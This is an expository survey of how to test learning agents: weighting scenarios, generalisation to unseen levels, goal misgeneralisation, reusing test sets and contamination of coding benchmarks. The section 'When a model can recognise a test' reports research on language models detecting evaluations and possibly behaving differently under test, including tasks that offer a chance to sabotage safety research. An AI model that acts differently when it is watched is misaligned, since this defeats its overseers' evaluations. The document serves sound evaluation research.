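The generator's code therefore determines how common each type of level is. Suppose it sets the number of enemies by rolling two dice. Six of the 36 outcomes give seven enemies and one gives twelve, so uniformly drawn seeds produce about six times as many levels with seven enemies as with twelve. The test also weights behaviours unequally. If running right is enough to solve 90% of levels, then 90% of the test measures running right, even with billions of seeds.

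In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) built level generators for four arcade games, with a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. They estimated that there are about $10^8$ possible levels at low difficulty and $10^{24}$ at high difficulty. Drawing the setting uniformly and then generating a level will produce many easy levels, whereas drawing uniformly from a pool of all the easy and hard levels will produce an easy one only about once in $10^{16}$ draws.

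What counts as a uniform draw of a physical parameter depends on the scale used to measure it. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 1, and about 100 metres if it is 0.1, because stopping distance is inversely proportional to friction. Suppose a road is slippery if its friction is below 0.2, which means a stopping distance above 50 metres. Then 11% of roads are slippery if the tester draws friction uniformly between 0.1 and 1, but 56% are if the tester draws stopping distance uniformly between 10 and 100 metres. A parameter with no upper limit, such as mass, has no uniform distribution until the tester picks a limit.

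In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) objects that randomising over simulated environments requires "arbitrary distributional assumptions". Jiang adds that as the space of designs grows, random draws can become less likely to include the environments an agent would learn from.

### When equal weights are harmless

If a policy scores the same in every scenario, all weights give the same average. Equal weights are also a reasonable convention when nobody has a reason to care about one scenario more than another, as with Procgen seeds. Researchers comparing algorithms on those seeds mainly need to agree on the weights.

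Weighting scenarios equally means judging them equally important when they differ in ways that matter outside the benchmark. Suppose we test two driving policies, each on 100 dry-road, 100 wet-road and 100 icy-road scenarios, and score them by the share of journeys they complete safely and on time. In a mild town, 90% of journeys are on dry roads, 9% on wet roads and 1% on ice. In a northern town, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

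| Policy | Dry | Wet | Icy | Equal weights | Mild town | Northern town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Cautious | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The cautious policy looks much better with equal weights, but the fast one has the higher average in the mild town. The town's council might still prefer the cautious policy because it cares about ice more than its frequency would suggest. The council can then give ice extra weight in its true measure, as long as it says so.

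### Reweighting the scores

The averages for the two towns did not need new tests. Let $\nu$ be the test measure and $\mu$ the true measure. Multiplying and dividing by $\nu(\theta)$ gives

$$J_\mu(\pi) = \sum_\theta \nu(\theta)\,\frac{\mu(\theta)}{\nu(\theta)}\,R_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\nu}\big[w(\theta)\,R_\theta(\pi)\big], \qquad w(\theta) = \frac{\mu(\theta)}{\nu(\theta)}$$

The tester multiplies each score by its weight $w$ and averages the results. For the mild town, the weights are $0.9/(1/3) = 2.7$ for dry roads, 0.27 for wet roads and 0.03 for ice. The average weight under $\nu$ is 1, so the error from not reweighting is a covariance:

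$$J_\mu(\pi) - J_\nu(\pi) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\theta\sim\nu}\big(w(\theta),\,R_\theta(\pi)\big)$$

Weighting all test scenarios equally gives the right average whenever the scenarios that the test over- or under-represents are, on balance, no harder or easier for the policy than the others.

Reweighting reduces precision, because a few heavily weighted scores dominate the average. If scores vary equally on each type of road, the 300 reweighted scenarios are about as informative as

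$$\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2} = \frac{300^2}{736} \approx 122$$

scenarios allocated to the three types in the mild town's own proportions.

The method fails if the true measure includes a type of scenario that the test measure never produces. The weight for that type would have a zero denominator, and the test would have no score to multiply by it. Drawing more test scenarios from the same measure does not help, because they will not include that type either.

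### How much a mismatch can cost

Without scores for the missing scenarios, the tester can still limit the error. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_\theta |\mu(\theta)-\nu(\theta)|$$

Both distributions sum to 1, so the excess of $\mu$ over $\nu$ in some scenarios equals the excess of $\nu$ over $\mu$ in the others, and each excess equals the distance. Now

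$$J_\mu(\pi) - J_\nu(\pi) = \sum_\theta \big(\mu(\theta)-\nu(\theta)\big)R_\theta(\pi)$$

With returns between 0 and 1, this difference is largest when the policy scores 1 wherever $\mu$ is greater and 0 everywhere else. Therefore

$$|J_\mu(\pi) - J_\nu(\pi)| \le \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)$$

For returns in a range of width $C$, the limit is $C$ times as large.

Suppose 2% of real journeys take place in fog, the test includes none, and the test otherwise matches real journeys exactly. The distance is then 0.02. If the policy's true average without fog is 0.95 and its unknown average in fog is $r$, its overall average is

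$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02\,r$$

The overall average lies between 0.931 and 0.951. If 0.95 is instead a score from 1,000 test journeys, Hoeffding's margin of 0.043 also applies, and the overall average could be as low as $0.98 \times 0.907 \approx 0.889$. Sampling then adds more uncertainty than fog does.

The result is reassuring only for the average over all journeys. During a week of constant fog, the distance between the test distribution and the distribution of journeys is 1, so the test guarantees nothing. If an accident in fog scores −100, the range of scores is 101, and the 2% of journeys missing from the test could change the average by about 2.

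Because the bound covers every possible policy, it doesn't account for how similar scenarios are. The distance between a uniform distribution over 200 Procgen levels and one over billions is almost 1, yet agents sometimes do nearly as well on new levels as on their training levels. Applying the bound also requires the share of each type of scenario, which a tester who has only seeds may not know.

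### Three protocols for seeded environments

When the researcher can choose only an environment's seed, Kirk and colleagues see the number of training seeds as the only meaningful choice for a test. They describe three protocols.

| Training scenarios | Test scenarios | Use |
|---|---|---|
| One seed | All seeds | No examples in purely seeded environments, probably because it is too hard |
| A small set of seeds | All seeds | Procgen |
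| All seeds except a few | The seeds left out | Common in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds, and in versions of the dungeon game *NetHack* |

Training on a small set of seeds tests whether an agent can learn general skills from limited variety, while training on nearly all seeds mostly tests whether the learning algorithm works well and rules out little more than memorising. Kirk and colleagues still recommend the latter as the standard for all reinforcement learning, because it resembles more real uses than testing on the training scenarios does.

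Kirk and colleagues criticise purely seeded benchmarks because a researcher cannot test one kind of variation at a time. If an agent fails on new seeds, the researcher can't tell from its score whether the cause was more enemies, longer levels or unfamiliar colours. To find out, someone has to label the generated levels or rewrite the generator to expose its settings. Reweighting the levels would require the same labels. Of the 52 environments in their survey, 20 use seeded generation, some alongside adjustable settings. They favour such combinations, in which a generator supplies variety while the researcher controls the features of interest. In Obstacle Tower, for example, an algorithm generates the floor plans and the researcher can change the visual theme.

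### Interpolation and extrapolation

With adjustable settings, a researcher can choose test scenarios inside or outside the range used in training. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which friction and gravity vary one at a time during training, each between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1.

| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation: the combination is within the training set |
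| 0.5 | 0.9 | Combinatorial interpolation: both values occurred in training, but not together |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation: friction is outside the training range |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation: both values are outside the range |

They expect interpolation along an ordered scale, such as friction, to be easiest, followed by new combinations involving unordered features, such as object types, and then extrapolation along an ordered scale. They expect extrapolation to entirely new types to be hardest. Standard methods give no reason to expect correct behaviour at values the agent has not encountered, so success requires prior knowledge, strong assumptions about the variation, or adaptation during the test.

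Zhao and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with PPO, then tested it with its mass and the wind, friction and gravity drawn from bell curves centred on the standard values. The wider the curve, the further a typical test was from the training conditions.

| Spread in testing | Return after training on standard values | Return after training with a spread of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,725 | 3,418 |
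| 0.2 | 3,229 | 2,985 |
| 0.4 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

The walker lost about a third of its return at the widest spread, and changes in mass hurt it more than wind. Varied training did not help here, although it often did in the study's other tasks. Since the spread in real use is unknown, the study also summed returns over a range of spreads. This sum weights each spread equally, so it is another use of a uniform measure.

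Across seven variants of PPO, this combined score correlated negatively with training return in four of five tasks, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.63. The paper concludes that choosing algorithms by training return often selects the less robust ones. With only seven variants, however, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these figures support only the weaker conclusion that training return is a poor guide to robustness.

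### From generated levels to human-made ones

A generator's settings may also leave out what its users care about. Justesen and colleagues trained agents on generated levels, with a new level in every episode, and tested them on other generated levels and on five human-made levels per game. For each game, the table shows the agent that did best on difficult generated levels, with averages over the five human-made levels.

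| Game | Difficult generated levels | Human-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 32.4 of 51.8 points (63%) | 28.4 of 46.0 (62%) |
| Zelda | 4.5 of 6.9 (66%) | 2.4 of 8.4 (29%) |
| Boulderdash | 8.3 of 29.8 (28%) | 7.0 of 50.0 (14%) |
| Frogs | 0.57 of 1 (57%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the agent won more than half of the generated levels and none of the human-made ones. A test on held-out generated levels would not have revealed the failure on human-made levels.

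To compare human-made levels with generated ones, the researchers generated 1,000 levels for each game, reduced each level to a point on a two-dimensional map and looked for clusters. The human-made Solarfox levels fell inside clusters of generated ones. All the human-made Boulderdash levels fell far outside the clusters, because they have a fixed amount of open space while the generated levels look like caves. One human-made Frogs level has a river on the player's starting row, which the generator never produces.

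The map does not explain why the agents failed on the other four Frogs levels, which lay close to a cluster of generated ones, and the researchers are unsure of the reason. In addition, the Solarfox result comes from a single training run. Another result from Zelda supports the researchers' conclusion that the generator's design matters. After 60 million steps, agents trained on only four human-made levels scored 1.91 on the fifth, whereas agents trained on an endless supply of generated levels of increasing difficulty scored 0.96. This is only one test level, but it suggests that training on a few scenarios from the right distribution can be more useful than training on any number from the wrong one.

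### The coin at the end of the level

The Frogs agents failed at the task itself. In a harder case, the agent stays skilful on new scenarios but uses its skill for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million timesteps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, as in the ordinary game. With this many training levels, agents do about as well on new levels of the same kind as on the training levels, so they would have scored high on a standard held-out test.

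The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable place in each test level. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It picked up the coin only a little more often than it would have by accident, a rate they measured with an invisible coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains capable in new scenarios but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

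No held-out test with the coin at the end can detect this. Let $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ be a policy that goes to the coin and $\pi_{\text{right}}$ one that goes to the right-hand end. If the test measure $\nu$ includes only levels with the coin at the end, then

$$R_\theta(\pi_{\text{coin}}) = R_\theta(\pi_{\text{right}}) \quad \text{whenever } \nu(\theta) > 0$$

The two policies have the same average score under $\nu$ and the same distribution of test scores, however many levels the tester uses. Both may have a generalisation gap of zero. Reweighting cannot help either, because levels with the coin elsewhere have no probability under $\nu$. The held-out score is a valid estimate only for levels with the coin at the end.

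The reward function rewarded only the coin, so it was not at fault either. The two goals were indistinguishable in training, so the outcome depended on which was easier to learn. In a further test, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it and continued right in all 114 episodes that got that far. Yet the critic, which predicts future return, gave its highest values just in front of the wall.

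A little variety in training helped a great deal. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went to the coin much more often in the test, and more such levels improved the result further. The researchers found similar failures in other games:

- In mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner after the cheese had moved. Moving the cheese around within a small region near the corner during training was not enough to prevent this.
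- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and trained where chests outnumbered keys two to one. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

Calling the gem a mistake assumes that the designer cared about shape and not colour, which nothing in training indicated. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of choice in 108 maze agents, each trained to reach one object or two in succession. They offered every agent 276 pairs of objects and fitted a single score per object, leaving out some of the pairs. For about 90% of the pairs left out, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent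 would reach more often, so its choices were far from random. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow-gem result, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. These are small, artificial mazes, but the two studies suggest that a designer should test such choices directly instead of relying on a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

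### Training against the worst scenario

A designer who thinks of moving the coin from the end of the level can add levels where it is elsewhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a remedy for designers who have not identified the misleading goal in advance. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is perfect for the misleading goal can do badly on the true goal, as when the coin is away from the end.

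They first explain why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that runs right is optimal in all the other levels, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of that best average, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at this policy. This is the total variation argument again, and it shows that the failure is possible but not how likely it is.

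Their remedy replaces the average with the worst case. The regret of a policy in a scenario is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible there, and the designer looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \Big[\max_{\pi'} R_\theta(\pi') - R_\theta(\pi)\Big]$$

A policy that ignores a moved coin has high regret in levels where the coin has moved, however rare they are in the original distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has a maximum regret of zero. Any policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under any distribution over those levels.

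Real training methods only approximate this objective. One method the researchers tested stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and repeatedly trains the agent on them. Another, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels. The researchers compared these methods with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels in three grid worlds, including one with cheese usually in a corner and another with keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

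Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid the failure in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the third task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL was robust in all three tasks with any nonzero share of distinguishing levels when it could use the exact best return for each level.

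A designer seldom knows that exact value. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has earned in a level, which is too low if the agent has never played the level well. In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training, because its regret estimates led it to choose the wrong levels.

The guarantee is also limited to levels that the training system can produce. When the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. And the reward must be correct in these unusual levels, where a designer is most likely to have overlooked something.

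Focusing on the worst case can also lower average performance when the agent cannot tell scenarios apart. Suppose the hopping robot without a gravity sensor meets low gravity in 99% of scenarios. A soft push averages 0.99 but has a regret of 1 in high gravity. The moderate push has a regret of 0.3 at either gravity level, so minimax regret selects it, although its average is only 0.7. Minimax regret therefore suits a designer who wants good performance in every possible scenario, or who does not trust any estimate of how common each one is.

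### When a model can recognise a test

A language model may receive different inputs in tests and in use even if the tasks are the same. For example, simulated users and files can look artificial. If the model behaves differently when it detects such signs, its test score is an average over scenarios that differ from its users' scenarios in a way that affects its behavior. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

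Many current models can detect signs of a test when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could also separate test prompts from real ones using six models' internal activations. Neither result shows that a model acts on the difference.

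In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate two ways a model may recognise that it is being tested. The environment may look fake, or the task may be one that the model would rarely meet outside a test. When they ran ordinary coding tasks through a carefully built simulation, the best model could pick out the simulated transcript from a pair only 62% of the time. Transcripts in which a model had a chance to sabotage safety research were easier to recognise. The researchers argue that suspicion caused by the task does little harm if the same tasks are equally common in deployment, because the model would then be suspicious there too.

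Developers also check whether models mention being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model does so in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in a test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so similar rates do not show that the model treats tests and real use alike.

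## Keeping the test scenarios unseen

A language model may recognise a test because the same scenarios were in its training data. Its score is then misleading, even if the test looks natural. The average score on held-out scenarios is an unbiased estimate of a policy's true average only if the policy does not depend on which scenarios the tester drew.

In the example of the 1,000 mazes with four exits, a lookup table could store the answers to the 100 mazes used to test it. A designer who keeps the test mazes out of training can still try many policies on them and release the one with the highest score, but that score will be partly due to luck. Or the designer can look through the test mazes, notice that the correct exit is never on the north side, and build that rule into the policy. The policy's score would then be poor evidence of how well it does in the other 900 mazes, even if it had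 never run in any of the test mazes before.

### Fitting, overfitting and three test designs

Whiteson and colleagues (2011) describe an evaluation as an interaction between an evaluator and a designer who wants the highest possible score. They don't think designers usually cheat, since most bias is unintentional. But if a test is safe against a purely self-interested designer, an honest designer doesn't have to worry about using too much prior knowledge.

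In their terms, fitting is adapting an algorithm to the conditions it is meant for, and overfitting is adapting it to the evaluation at the expense of those conditions. Tuning a helicopter controller for light winds, for example, is fitting if the helicopter will only ever fly in light winds, but overfitting if only the test was limited to them. By these definitions, fitting is always desirable and overfitting never is, but no one can tell them apart until the designer specifies the true measure.

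The 2011 paper proposes three ways to organise a test.

| Design | What the designer knows | Main protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The distribution, but not the test draws | The designer cannot tailor an agent to particular test scenarios | The agent may fit a distribution that is wrong |
| Secret | A fixed set of tuning scenarios | The designer cannot tailor an agent to the distribution either | A trusted third party must keep the secret |
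| Meta-generalised | A distribution over distributions | The agent must cope with several possible distributions, without any secrecy | The test needs many more trials |

In the open design, the designer can practise on any number of scenarios from the published distribution. The evaluator then draws new ones for the test, so the designer can't look them up beforehand. Whiteson and colleagues argued in 2009 that designers should be encouraged to fit the published distribution as well as possible, and that the evaluator can widen it once scores approach the maximum. However, the distribution may be a guess. If the evaluator knows little about typical winds, an agent can fit the assumed winds perfectly and do badly in real ones, which the 2011 paper calls uncertainty overfitting.

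The secret design guards against this by hiding the distribution. It also lets an evaluator run a test without writing the distribution down, as long as someone can collect example scenarios. However, the distribution has to stay secret for as long as people want to compare new agents with old ones. Whiteson and colleagues therefore thought the design was practical mainly for one-off events such as competitions.

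In a meta-generalised test of the helicopter, the evaluator could first draw a region with its own typical winds, run a series of flights there, and then repeat this for other regions. The agent can learn about a region from one flight to the next. Merging the regions into one distribution would remove that opportunity, because the flights would then be independent draws.

### The price of picking the best score

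A test set also becomes less reliable when a designer uses it to choose between policies. The earlier Hoeffding margin for $k$ policies fixed in advance applies here too. With $m$ test scenarios, it is $\sqrt{\ln(2k/\delta)/(2m)}$. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses the same bound for entries in a machine learning competition. The table gives the margin at 95% confidence for scores between 0 and 1.

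| Policies compared | Margin with 100 scenarios | Scenarios needed for a margin of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.14 | 100 |
| 10 | ±0.17 | about 160 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | about 225 |
| 1,000 | ±0.23 | about 290 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.30 | about 475 |

The gap between the best policy's score and its true success rate grows slowly with the number of policies tested, but it is still large enough to mislead. If 1,000 policies each have a true success rate of 0.50 and their errors on 100 scenarios are independent, the best of them will typically score about 0.66.

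The designer can avoid the problem by choosing an agent on one set of scenarios, usually called the validation set, and scoring it on another. In their own experiment, Whiteson and colleagues tried 3,024 combinations of settings for each of three types of agent on 25 tuning environments, then tested only the best combination for each type on 100 new ones. If the scores had lain between 0 and 1, the margin of error would have been about 0.48 for each winner's tuning score and 0.14 for its test score.

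### When each score shapes the next policy

The formula requires all $k$ policies to exist before anyone sees a test score. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with the usual practice, in which a researcher tests one model, looks at the result and then designs the next. Each new model can then contain information about the test set, even if the researcher sees only average scores.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits this. In a maze version of the attack, a contestant can see 100 test mazes, each with two exits and no sign, but doesn't know which exits are correct. The contestant submits 1,000 policies that each store a randomly chosen exit for every maze, and learns only each policy's average score. About half of the policies will score 0.50 or more, and on average these choose the correct exit slightly more often than chance. The contestant keeps these policies and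 takes their majority vote on each maze.

| Policy | Score on the 100 test mazes | Average on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 1,000 | about 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Majority vote of those scoring at least 0.50 | about 0.96 | 0.50 |

The voting policy is only one more submission, but it combines hundreds of small hints. Blum and Hardt prove that the error from this attack can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/m}$, whereas the error from choosing among policies fixed in advance grows only with $\sqrt{\ln k/m}$.

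*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to measure the damage by counting the bits of feedback. If all the feedback from the test set fits into $b$ bits, the designer can end up with at most $2^b$ different policies, and the formula above applies with $k = 2^b$. Learning which of 1,000 policies did best takes about 10 bits and gives the margin of 0.23. Learning all 1,000 scores, each with 101 possible values, takes about 6,700 bits and gives a margin of 4.8, which is too large to guarantee anything.

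This can happen without anyone deliberately attacking the test set. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who predicts a yes-or-no label from 10,000 attributes, all of them random noise. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones and, as a precaution, kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets. A classifier built from the 500 strongest attributes had an accuracy of over 63% on the held-out examples, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

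### Giving away less of the test set

Both 2015 papers propose remedies that reduce the feedback. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, answers the analyst's questions without giving direct access to the held-out data. For each question, it compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If they are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. It stops answering after a fixed number of these noisy answers.

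The number of questions Thresholdout can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted answers grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the simulation with random attributes, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set. When 20 of the attributes carried some information, the analyst could still find a good classifier. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover it, but it does show that the idea works in practice.

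If a reinforcement learner scores much higher on its training levels than on new ones, nearly every question would use up part of the budget. But the proof holds wherever the first estimate comes from, so a designer could use the average on a set of validation levels instead.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is designed for public rankings. It publishes a contestant's new score only if it beats that contestant's previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step of 0.1, a contestant can see only about ten improvements, however many policies they submit, so most submissions reveal very little. In a simulated attack on a ranking based on 4,000 labels, the ordinary ranking became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance.

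The Ladder also had little effect on the rankings in a real competition. When Blum and Hardt used it to rerun 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest, the few changes among the top ten were too small to be statistically significant. Its formal guarantee is weak, though. With 10,000 test scenarios, 1,000 submissions and a step of 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.2, compared with 0.014 for a single policy that never used the test set. The Ladder also gives no separate score to a policy that fails to improve on the previous best, and contestants can get around it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

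### Less damage than the theory allows

In ordinary use, repeated testing has done much less harm than these attacks. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 classification contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Contestants saw their scores on one part of the test set throughout the contest, and Kaggle used the other part only for the final ranking. The two scores agreed closely in most contests. Among the best submissions, any overfitting typically amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy.

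The researchers found another cause for most of the exceptions. One contest used brain recordings from seven people and did not divide them randomly between the two parts. Another had only 209 examples in each part. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that differences between distributions may be a more pressing problem than reusing a test set.

Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled photographs, by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes most of these drops to a shift in the kind of images. The models kept almost the same ranking, which would be surprising if the leading ones had mainly been exploiting the old test images.

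Fregonara and colleagues also measured the effect of tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 image and language models, trying 30 random combinations of settings at a time, and compared choosing the settings on a validation set with choosing them on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three language tasks with smaller test sets. When every model had this advantage, the best model on each of the five benchmarks stayed the same. When only one model had it, it overtook at least one competitor in 18 of 40 cases. A shared bias may therefore leave a ranking unchanged even though every score is too high.

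Blum and Hardt suggest that the damage is limited partly because researchers who only check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are, in effect, using the Ladder. Random search also exploits a test set only weakly, since no trial builds on the last, and Fregonara and colleagues warn that methods which learn from earlier results could overfit more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from tuning too closely to validation scores in about 60% of the searches it analysed, but harm in the rest.

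All of this evidence comes from classifiers, most of them tested on hundreds or thousands of examples. Luck has more effect on the results when agents are tested on only 100 mazes, and none of the evidence applies if the agent has trained on the test mazes.

### Coding tasks with public answers

For language-model agents, the designer may be unable to tell whether the test scenarios were in the training data. In each SWE-bench task, an agent receives a real problem report from an open-source software project and must repair the code, and software tests check whether the repair works. The project's own repair is public, and companies that train language models collect vast amounts of public code. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the 500-task Verified version "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench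 Pro.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated how much contamination raises the scores. They gave each model the beginnings of distinctive pieces of a project's code and checked whether it could complete them exactly, which would suggest it had trained on that project. They also checked whether the official repair was still in the project's code at the end of the model's training period. They treated the task as contaminated if both were true. On three open models with known training data, this method usually distinguished contaminated tasks from clean ones.

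For the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified as of October 2025, removing the contaminated tasks lowered success rates by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original values. Part of this fall occurred because the remaining tasks were harder on average. Tasks that would take a person one to four hours made up 8% of the original set but 14% of the clean set for most of these entries. Weighting each difficulty level by its original share corrects for this. The table shows the entries with the smallest and largest falls.

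| Entry | All 500 tasks | 174 clean tasks | Clean tasks, original mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

After the correction, the drops are 1.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Wu and colleagues found the largest drops on the one-to-four-hour tasks, where every top entry lost more than 20% of its original success rate. But at most 25 of those tasks were clean, so a few unusually hard ones could account for much of the loss. On the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar test with 128 tasks, the drop reached 55.9% for one entry.

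The measured effect on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 42.5% for a model from 2023 to 5.2% for one from 2025. Wu and colleagues attribute this to better generalisation, but contamination of the "clean" tasks could also explain it. Their method detects only repairs that were still in the code at the end of the training period, and they acknowledge that it misses some that a model could have seen in older copies. If newer models have trained on more of these older copies, some of the "clean" tasks are contaminated too, and the difference between the groups would shrink even if generalisation had not improved.

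In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared tasks with disguised versions of themselves rather than with different tasks. They reworded the problem report, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. A human reviewer or the project's own tests checked that the problem remained the same.

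| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger drop is not directly comparable. For the three other models, renaming alone caused drops of 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the problem report had little or no effect. Most of the agents' extra work went into finding the right place in the code. On one task from the web framework Django, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same repair.

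To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation only weakly, because a fall in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant solving just four or five fewer tasks, a difference that chance could easily hide.

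A drop after renaming also doesn't prove that a model had memorised answers. The drop may instead reflect general knowledge of Django, which is useful for repairing it. A separate experiment gives more direct evidence of memorisation. Models received a task's identifier and fragments of the problem report, but no access to the code. For each model, human judges found that the responses to more than 65% of tasks contained task-specific details missing from the prompt. In more than 18% of tasks, the responses reproduced parts of the actual repair or of the tests.

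Developers have started to screen for memorised tasks. According to the coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic did so for its Opus 4.7 model and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores. *SWE Atlas* also compared agents' successful solutions with the official ones and found little overlap. The low overlap rules out word-for-word copying, but as Wu and colleagues point out, a model can remember how to fix a bug and write the fix differently.

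### New tasks and hidden games

The most direct defence is to use tasks that did not exist when the model was trained. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live do this by continually adding recent problem reports. Chen and colleagues object that such collections are small and cover fewer kinds of problem. Scores on them are also hard to compare with scores on older benchmarks. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.27% of the new SWE-rebench tasks. Without a measure of how hard the two sets are, nobody can tell how much of that difference is due to contamination.

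A public replacement may not stay informative for long either. OpenAI later reported that the best models' success rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise may reflect better models, greater familiarity with the tasks, or both.

ARC-AGI-3 relies more heavily on hidden tests. It consists of small interactive games in which an agent has to explore to work out what to do. In the preview version, entrants could develop their agents on three public games and were ranked on three private ones, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). Each game had eight to ten levels, and each level introduced something new to the agent.

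The full version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), has a public set that mainly demonstrates the format, a semi-private set for testing leading models through their companies' servers, and a fully private set for the official competition. Testing on the semi-private set carries a small risk of leakage because the games leave the organisers' control. The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, had about ten public tasks for every private one, and the new version reverses that balance.

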